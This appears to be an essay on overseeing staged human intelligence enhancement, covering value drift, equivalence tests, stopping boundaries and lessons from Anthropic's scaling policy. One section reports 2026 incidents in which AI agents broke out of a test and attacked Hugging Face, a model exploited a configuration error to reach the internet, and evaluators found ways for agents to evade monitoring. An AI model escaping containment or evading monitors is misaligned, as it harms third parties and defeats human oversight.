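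Löb's theorem is no obstacle to staged enhancement, because a human panel would not demand a logical proof. But a related problem remains if people at stage 4 trust those at stage 5 because "they reason as we do". That trust is only as justified as the stage 4 group's trust in its own reasoning. The group needs independent evidence, such as a record of forecasts that came true or the opinion of people who haven't taken the steps.

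### Telling a legitimate change from corruption

These arguments may seem to count against ordinary change as well, because people change by approved steps all the time. A girl of 15 who wants to be a revolutionary may be a cautious tax lawyer at 45, after a series of choices that each made sense to her when she made them. Her younger self would be appalled, but hardly anyone would say that the lawyer's values therefore don't count. Many countries gave the vote to richer men, later to poorer men and later still to women. Plenty of people who supported the early reforms would have refused the last one, and they would have been wrong. Likewise, if people at stage 0 would refuse stage 10, they may be wrong to do so.

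In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, the philosopher Hugh LaFollette says that slippery-slope arguments are especially likely to be vague, that they sway people even when the details are missing, and that there is usually a better argument for whatever is sound in them. Alexander also gives a case where a first step didn't lead to others. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without trouble, and the exception seems to have become a stable limit. It is fair to ask anyone who opposes a first step because of the tenth to explain how one would lead to the other. Alexander's rule offers the answer that the first step may make people less willing to refuse the second, and examiners can test this.

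If people at stage 0 would refuse to become like those at stage 10, but people at stage 10 approve of themselves, neither opinion settles the matter. The ten approvals in between don't settle it either, because the later ones come from people whose values may be the problem. People at stage 0 have to look at how the change came about.

Gandhi's change is plainly corruption, because the drug lowers his reluctance to kill without giving him an argument or teaching him anything new about killing. People who came to support votes for women, by contrast, had usually heard arguments for it and had seen women do things they had thought women couldn't do. An increase in ability might help a volunteer see a reason she had missed, directly change what she wants, or do both at once. She will probably be able to give reasons in either case, since able people are good at finding them.

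Examiners can test those reasons by giving them to unenhanced people, with plenty of time to think, and seeing whether any of them are persuaded. Suppose people at stage 5 decide that eating meat is wrong. If their argument also persuades many people at stage 0, enhancement probably helped them find it sooner. If it persuades nobody below stage 5, it may be too difficult for others to follow or it may be an excuse, and examiners should wait for more evidence.

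Examiners could also compare methods. If people who gained five points from an implant become less honest, and people who gained five points from a gene edit don't, the change probably came from the implant rather than from greater understanding.

How a volunteer talks about her old opinion is also informative. Someone who has learned something can usually say why the old view appealed to her and what changed her mind. In Alexander's story, the Gandhi who has taken five pills thinks of the original with contempt, as a "stuck-up goody-goody", and gives no reason for having changed his mind.

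It also matters who gains from a conclusion. Men who voted for women's suffrage were giving up some of their own power. If enhanced people conclude that they should have fewer overseers, that deserves more suspicion than if they conclude that they should be paid less. A self-serving conclusion can still be correct, but it needs better evidence.

The most important difference is whether the change leaves people able to discover that it was a mistake. After women gained the vote, opponents of women's suffrage could still argue against it and stand for election. Each of Gandhi's pills makes the next one easier to accept and gives him less reason to reconsider. A programme should not build on a step that makes people less willing to listen to critics, even if those people defend the change with arguments that nobody can fault.

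## Deciding whether to take the next step

Going ahead whenever examiners have found nothing wrong is a bad rule, because a weak check can easily miss a real problem. With 50 people per group, examiners would miss a drift of 0.1 SD 92 times out of 100. The rule would also give impatient programme leaders a reason to test even fewer people.

A better rule puts the burden of proof on the programme. The next step goes ahead only if the evidence shows that divergence from stage 0 is within the tolerance. If the evidence is unclear, the programme does not take the step.

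### Showing that a difference is small

Statisticians have a method for this, called an equivalence test. It assumes that two groups differ by at least some stated amount and looks for evidence that the difference is smaller, whereas an ordinary test assumes that the groups are the same and looks for evidence that they differ. Medical researchers use equivalence tests to check whether a cheaper drug is neither better nor worse than an expensive one, according to *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Psychologists became interested when they began repeating suspicious experiments, including one that had seemed to show people predicting the future. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, they wanted a way to publish an informative result when they found no effect.

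The usual version is a pair of tests. If the tolerance for a change in willingness to mislead is 0.2 SD, the examiners proceed as follows:

1. They assume that the newer group is at least 0.2 SD more willing to mislead than stage 0. They reject this if scores as low as the ones they observed would then occur less than 5 per cent of the time.
2. They assume that the newer group is at least 0.2 SD *less* willing, and test that in the same way.
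3. The group passes only if the results rule out both assumptions.

As a shortcut, examiners take the observed difference and add a margin of 1.645 times the typical chance error on each side. The group passes if the whole range lies between −0.2 and +0.2 SD.

Suppose two groups of 50 differ by 0.1 SD. That is far below the alarm line of 0.39 SD, so an ordinary test finds no drift. But the typical error is 0.2 SD, so the range runs from −0.23 to +0.43 SD, and the group fails the equivalence test. The examiners have not found a problem, and they have not ruled one out either. All four combinations of the two tests can occur:

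| Observed difference | People per group | Range | Does an ordinary test find drift? | Is the divergence shown to be within 0.2 SD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 50 | −0.23 to 0.43 | No | No |
| 0.50 SD | 50 | 0.17 to 0.83 | Yes | No |
| 0.02 SD | 1,000 | −0.05 to 0.09 | No | Yes |
| 0.10 SD | 2,000 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the drift is real but small enough to accept. The rule here depends entirely on the tolerance, which *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* treats as the smallest effect that would matter. People at stage 0 should set the tolerance before the first step, because anyone who sets it after seeing the results can make any group pass.

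### How many people the test needs

If there is truly no difference, examiners would like the group to pass at least 80 per cent of the time. Luck can spoil the result in either direction, so they allow a 10 per cent chance on each side, which takes another 1.28 typical errors. The tolerance therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, times the typical error. With *n* people in each group and a tolerance of *t*, that gives:

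*n* = 17.1 / *t*²

Testing whether two groups differ by less than a tolerance of 0.2 SD takes about 430 people per group. With 50 per group, the test can only show that the difference is below about 0.6 SD. It can't show that the difference is below 0.2 SD even if the two averages are identical, because the margin of error is 0.33 SD. *Equivalence tests and sample size*, a chapter from an online statistics textbook, warns that equivalence tests may need far more people than ordinary tests and that small samples often give results nobody can interpret.

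A large stage 0 group helps here too:

| Tolerance | People needed in each of two equal groups | Enhanced people needed if 5,000 people were tested at stage 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,710 | 1,030 |
| 0.2 SD | 430 | 225 |
| 0.3 SD | 190 | 97 |
| 0.6 SD | 48 | 24 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume no drift. If the true drift is 0.1 SD, which the tolerance allows, two groups of 430 will pass only 43 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent takes about 1,240 people per group.

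A programme also has to pass repeated checks. If ten independent checks each have an 80 per cent chance of passing a group that hasn't changed, the chance that all ten pass it on the first attempt is only 11 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each check needs 99 per cent power, which requires about 890 people per group, or about 490 enhanced people if the stage 0 group has 5,000.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to enhance only a few exceptional researchers. With 20 people and an excellent stage 0 record, examiners could show only that the group's divergence is below about 0.65 SD. The average member of a group that had moved that far would be more willing to mislead than 74 per cent of people at stage 0.

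The programme could enhance 225 people to get its 20 researchers, but most of them would be taking a permanent risk mainly to provide evidence. It could test the method on people of average ability first, though the result might not hold for people who start at 145. Or it could keep the group at 20 and examine each person closely. That may be the most sensible choice, but the staff should then admit that they can't show the group's values have stayed within a tight tolerance, and should limit the power those 20 hold.

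### How clinical trials divide the decision

Drug developers also need large groups to establish safety and don't want to expose large groups to an unsafe drug. They deal with this by dividing the work into phases, each of which has to justify exposing more people in the next:

| Phase | What a drug trial has to show | What staged enhancement could show at the same point |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers | People tolerate the drug, and at what dose | One person, then 50, have come to no obvious harm, and the group's divergence is below about 0.4 SD |
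| 2: up to several hundred patients | The drug seems to work, and its common side effects are acceptable | Ability has risen as planned, and with 225 people divergence is below 0.2 SD |
| 3: several hundred to several thousand patients | The drug does better than a placebo, or well enough against the standard treatment | With 3,000 people and no cases, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 have become dangerous |

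A staged programme would have to go through something like this at every step. It could skip the third phase as long as it kept its groups small and did not plan to offer the step widely.

Large trials usually have a data monitoring committee as well. Its members, mostly doctors and at least one statistician, have no part in running the trial and no stake in the drug. They see the results for each group during the trial, which the people running it normally don't, and recommend whether to continue, change the plan or stop.

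If the committee checks the results five times and uses the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5 to 14 per cent. Trial designers therefore set stopping boundaries in advance, with a stricter threshold for each check, so that the overall chance stays at 5 per cent.

#### A stopping boundary worked through

Suppose 250 people will receive a step in five batches of 50, one batch a year. A committee compares everyone enhanced so far with the stage 0 group before it allows the next batch. The stage 0 group is so large that its sampling error hardly matters.

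A popular boundary, published by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming in 1979, sets the line for look *k* out of five at 2.04 × √(5/*k*) typical errors. At the first look that is 4.56 errors. With 50 people the typical error is 1/√50, or 0.14 SD, so the committee stops only if the group differs from stage 0 by more than 0.65 SD. Stuart Pocock had proposed a simpler boundary two years earlier, with the same line of 2.41 errors at every look:

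| Look | People enhanced so far | O'Brien–Fleming stops above | Pocock stops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.65 SD | 0.34 SD |
| 2 | 100 | 0.32 SD | 0.24 SD |
| 3 | 150 | 0.22 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 4 | 200 | 0.16 SD | 0.17 SD |
| 5 | 250 | 0.13 SD | 0.15 SD |

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes it very hard to stop early. This is sensible when early results look good, because a few lucky patients can make a useless drug look effective, but it is the wrong boundary for detecting harm. If a step moves values by 0.4 SD, their boundary would stop it after the first batch 4 per cent of the time, while Pocock's would stop it 66 per cent of the time. A staged programme should use Pocock's boundary, or one that makes it even easier to stop at the start.

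A step passes only if it never reaches the boundary and also passes the equivalence test. That test comes in year nine, because the last batch starts four years after the first and needs its own five-year wait. If every step takes nine years, the ten-step example takes 90 years.

#### What carries over from drug trials

The gradual increase in numbers, the independent committee and the boundaries written beforehand all apply here too. Where a boundary is set matters as much as having one. The Rennes protocol, for example, didn't require anyone to stop until there had been four severe reactions.

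The main difference from a drug trial is who might be harmed. Researchers running a drug trial watch for harm to patients, who accepted the risk and will complain if they feel ill. A volunteer who has become more ruthless may feel better than ever while harming people who never consented. The committee therefore needs evidence from people who work for the volunteers, lend them money or compete with them. It also needs members who can speak for the public, because the volunteers can't consent on everyone else's behalf.

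Trial committees also know roughly what to look for, such as deaths, heart attacks or abnormal blood tests. Staged enhancement has no agreed list of harms, and the worst outcome might be something nobody thought to measure. When a committee stops a drug trial, the patients stop taking the drug, but stopping a staged programme doesn't undo the enhancements people already have.

Drug-trial committees sometimes end a trial early because the drug works so well that withholding it from the placebo group would be unfair. An early success with enhancement is weak evidence about slow effects, so it's no reason to shorten the wait. Drug-trial committees also usually only advise the company that paid for the trial, which makes the decision, but an enhancement committee's refusal should be binding.

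### What to do after a doubtful result

Most results will probably be inconclusive. Suppose the first 50 people at a new stage differ from 5,000 people at stage 0 by 0.15 SD, with an uncertainty range of −0.08 to +0.38 SD. That difference is too small to set off an alarm but too uncertain to pass. The programme then has four options.

One option is to wait another five years and test again. The only drawback would be the delay, and the new results would show whether the difference is growing or was a temporary reaction to a new life. But the same 50 people would still be a small sample, so waiting would do little to rule out chance.

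Enlarging the group makes the result less subject to chance. The programme could enhance another 175 people at the same level. If the step causes no drift, the enlarged group will then pass about 80 per cent of the time. If the true drift is 0.15 SD, it will pass about 15 per cent of the time, and 225 people will have changed permanently instead of 50.

The programme could also go back to people at the previous stage and repeat the step with a changed method, such as a different implant. That takes at least five years and a new group of volunteers, and it doesn't help the first group. It also makes it tempting to keep trying methods until one passes. If five methods all push values to the edge of the tolerance or beyond, each has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is up to 23 per cent. The committee should count the failures and demand stronger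 evidence from each new method.

Finally, the programme could stop. The people already enhanced keep what they have gained, so a programme that ends at stage 4 has still produced people 20 points above stage 0. It gives up whatever later stages would have achieved, which might be very little or might be the solution to the alignment problem.

Waiting should usually come first because it puts nobody else at risk. The programme should also write down in advance how many times it may wait or enlarge the group before it has to stop. Otherwise it can treat every bad result as a reason to collect more data.

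### How a similar promise fared at Anthropic

Nobody has run a programme like this, but AI developers have promised to check each new system before building a stronger one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first to publish such a promise.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. Under the policy, the company would pause training if its models improved faster than its protections. It would test for danger every time effective compute (a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model had already passed a dangerous level, the company would lock down the model's files and decide whether to delete them.

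Anthropic also gave the tests a safety margin, aiming for them to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that just missed triggering one test could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, which would still be below the danger level. A tolerance needs the same kind of margin. If people at stage 0 would find a divergence of 0.3 SD unacceptable, and one more step might add 0.1 SD, the tolerance should be no more than 0.2 SD.

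The pause was meant to be an incentive. Anthropic said when it announced the policy that solving the safety problems would "unlock further scaling". The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. This is a good idea for any staged programme, because staff who will lose their jobs if a step fails are poor judges of whether it has failed.

In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the danger level. This reverses the burden of proof, as an equivalence test does. But the new version also dropped the sixfold margin, because the company no longer thought the science was good enough to determine how large it should be.

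#### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models had come close to the danger levels, but tests couldn't show whether they had passed them. A long laboratory study didn't settle this either, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might not be able to provide the strongest protections alone.

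The main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company now promises to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead, but only for as long as the lead lasts. It also promises a delay if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Version 3.0 also added regular public risk reports and a published list of nonbinding safety goals.

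Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April 2026, softened this a little by adding that the company may consider pausing in other situations too. Version 3.4, from July, keeps that addition and says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases, but doesn't require it to pause.

Outside opinion is divided. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, says many people who follow the company closely think it has broken its word. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund regret that the pause commitment is gone, but they never thought the company was likely to act on it. The policy's first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The second widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a danger level without similar protections. Williams and Freund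 conclude that it's better to be honest about a promise than to retain one that nobody will follow, though they note that Anthropic still largely grades "its own homework".

They also describe the company's incentive not to declare that it had passed a danger level, since doing so would have triggered expensive protections or even a pause. Any staged programme that loses its next step when examiners find drift has the same incentive not to find any, so it shouldn't employ or choose the examiners.

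In principle, the simple answer to Anthropic's difficulty with unclear tests is to treat an unclear result as a refusal. The company did something close to this when it adopted stronger protections for models that might have passed a danger level. Stopping altogether would be a much greater sacrifice, which is why the policy failed. An enhancement programme would be under less pressure from month to month, because a rival that skipped its checks would need years to gain anything from it. But a government that believed another country was ten years ahead could make the same argument as version 3.0 of the policy.

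### The pauses of 2026

AI developers stopped work several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

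In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October (the Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

These pauses are encouraging, because the companies stopped while their rivals were still working. But a visible incident prompted OpenAI's pauses, and a slow change in values might never produce one. The company also decided itself when it was safe to resume. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found ways for agents to avoid monitoring, and had not verified the company's fixes. And a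 company that can bear an 11-day pause, like the one in September, may not be able to bear a five-year wait, which is about 165 times as long.

### How long the programme has before advanced AI

The people most interested in enhancement want it to help with the danger from AI, so they will compare every wait between steps with their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 as the likely date of the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives this century.

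If there were a method that worked on adults and a programme began in 2027, with one group per step and a five-year wait before each check, the first check would come in 2032 and the fourth in 2047. The programme would complete no steps before OpenAI's target date and about one before the Metaculus date. If the programme selected embryos instead, the first children would reach 20 in about 2048. If the fast forecasts are right, a programme with these checks can't help unless people first stop or delay advanced AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

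In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a reader said enhancement would "very clearly" be slower to arrive than superhuman AI, but later changed this to "quite likely". The reader expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years and superhuman AI 1 to 10 years after that. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a substantial chance of having enough time for enhancement, and that starting sooner helps in any case.

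Someone who expects dangerous AI soon has a consistent argument for skipping checks. Suppose AI brings a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and one more step would remove a tenth of that risk. Waiting five years to check the last step then adds 0.5 percentage points of AI risk. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the last step did something equally disastrous, and the check would catch it half the time, checking removes 1 point of risk, so the wait is worthwhile. But if AI brings a 5 per cent risk each year, the same wait adds 2.5 points, more than checking removes.

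This argument's weak point is its assumption that one more step would remove a tenth of the risk. Five more points for 50 people probably wouldn't do that, at least in the early stages. The benefit might be larger in later stages, when the people are more capable, but the accumulated divergence is also larger by then. The programme could allow an emergency exception, but unenhanced people should decide when it applies, and Anthropic's experience suggests that exceptions grow.

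### Whether enhanced people could outgrow their regulators

Benson-Tilsen raises another doubt, called "intrinsic regulatory escape", in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Very intelligent enhanced people would be unlike anyone society has learned to deal with. Others would find it harder to understand their work, notice when they were lying or mistaken, pass on values to them, or punish them for bad behaviour. Benson-Tilsen worries mainly about laws against dangerous AI research, but the same problems apply to the checks on enhancement itself.

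At 50 people per stage this seems manageable. The average person at stage 10 would have an IQ of 150, and governments already regulate people that intelligent, though not always well. The number of enhanced people could matter more than how intelligent each one is. If a country of 60 million gave all ten steps to a million people, about 500,000 of them would have an IQ above 150, nearly 20 times as many as the country has today. Benson-Tilsen also fears that an early group of enhanced people might form a close community, share the same mistakes and persuade society to let them do something dangerous.

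Speed is the more serious problem. Benson-Tilsen argues that greater intelligence most helps work limited by a lack of ideas, such as research. Regulation is limited by other things, including the time needed to explain a danger, negotiate a law and let people get used to an unwelcome fact. Enhancement would therefore speed up the people being regulated more than the regulators. Past some point, the regulators might suddenly lose control, as Benson-Tilsen thinks can happen with tax evasion and film piracy.

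Hiring enhanced regulators would help only with the part of the job that depends on brainpower. Controlling equipment is more promising. Benson-Tilsen notes that governments can regulate AI research more easily when it needs an enormous data centre than when it needs only an ordinary computer. An implant that requires a surgical team and a specialised factory would be easy to control, but the technique for selecting cells in a dish would not be if it is as cheap as Benson-Tilsen expects.

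Volunteers might also be harder than average to regulate from the start. If enhancement is controversial, it will attract people who care little about other people's objections. Persecution could make them care even less.

### Whether the option to stop stays open

Brennan relies heavily on the claim that society could always withdraw between rounds. The law could keep that option open, but it is less clear that anyone would use it. If each round raises nearly everyone's intelligence, as Brennan intends, most of the people voting on the next round will have taken part in the last one, and soon nobody from stage 0 will be left to vote. A country might also be reluctant to stop while others continued.

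Brennan argues that a new technology doesn't need universal consent, pointing out that the world never voted on the internet or mobile phones, yet almost everyone now accepts them. The example also shows how the option to withdraw can disappear without anyone abolishing it, since no country could now give up the internet without enormous losses.

Under Brennan's arrangement, someone has to persuade a whole society to stop. A programme can make stopping easier by making it the default. Permission and funding could cover one step at a time and expire after each check, while people who have not taken the steps keep control of the equipment. The programme would then end unless someone showed that it was safe to continue.
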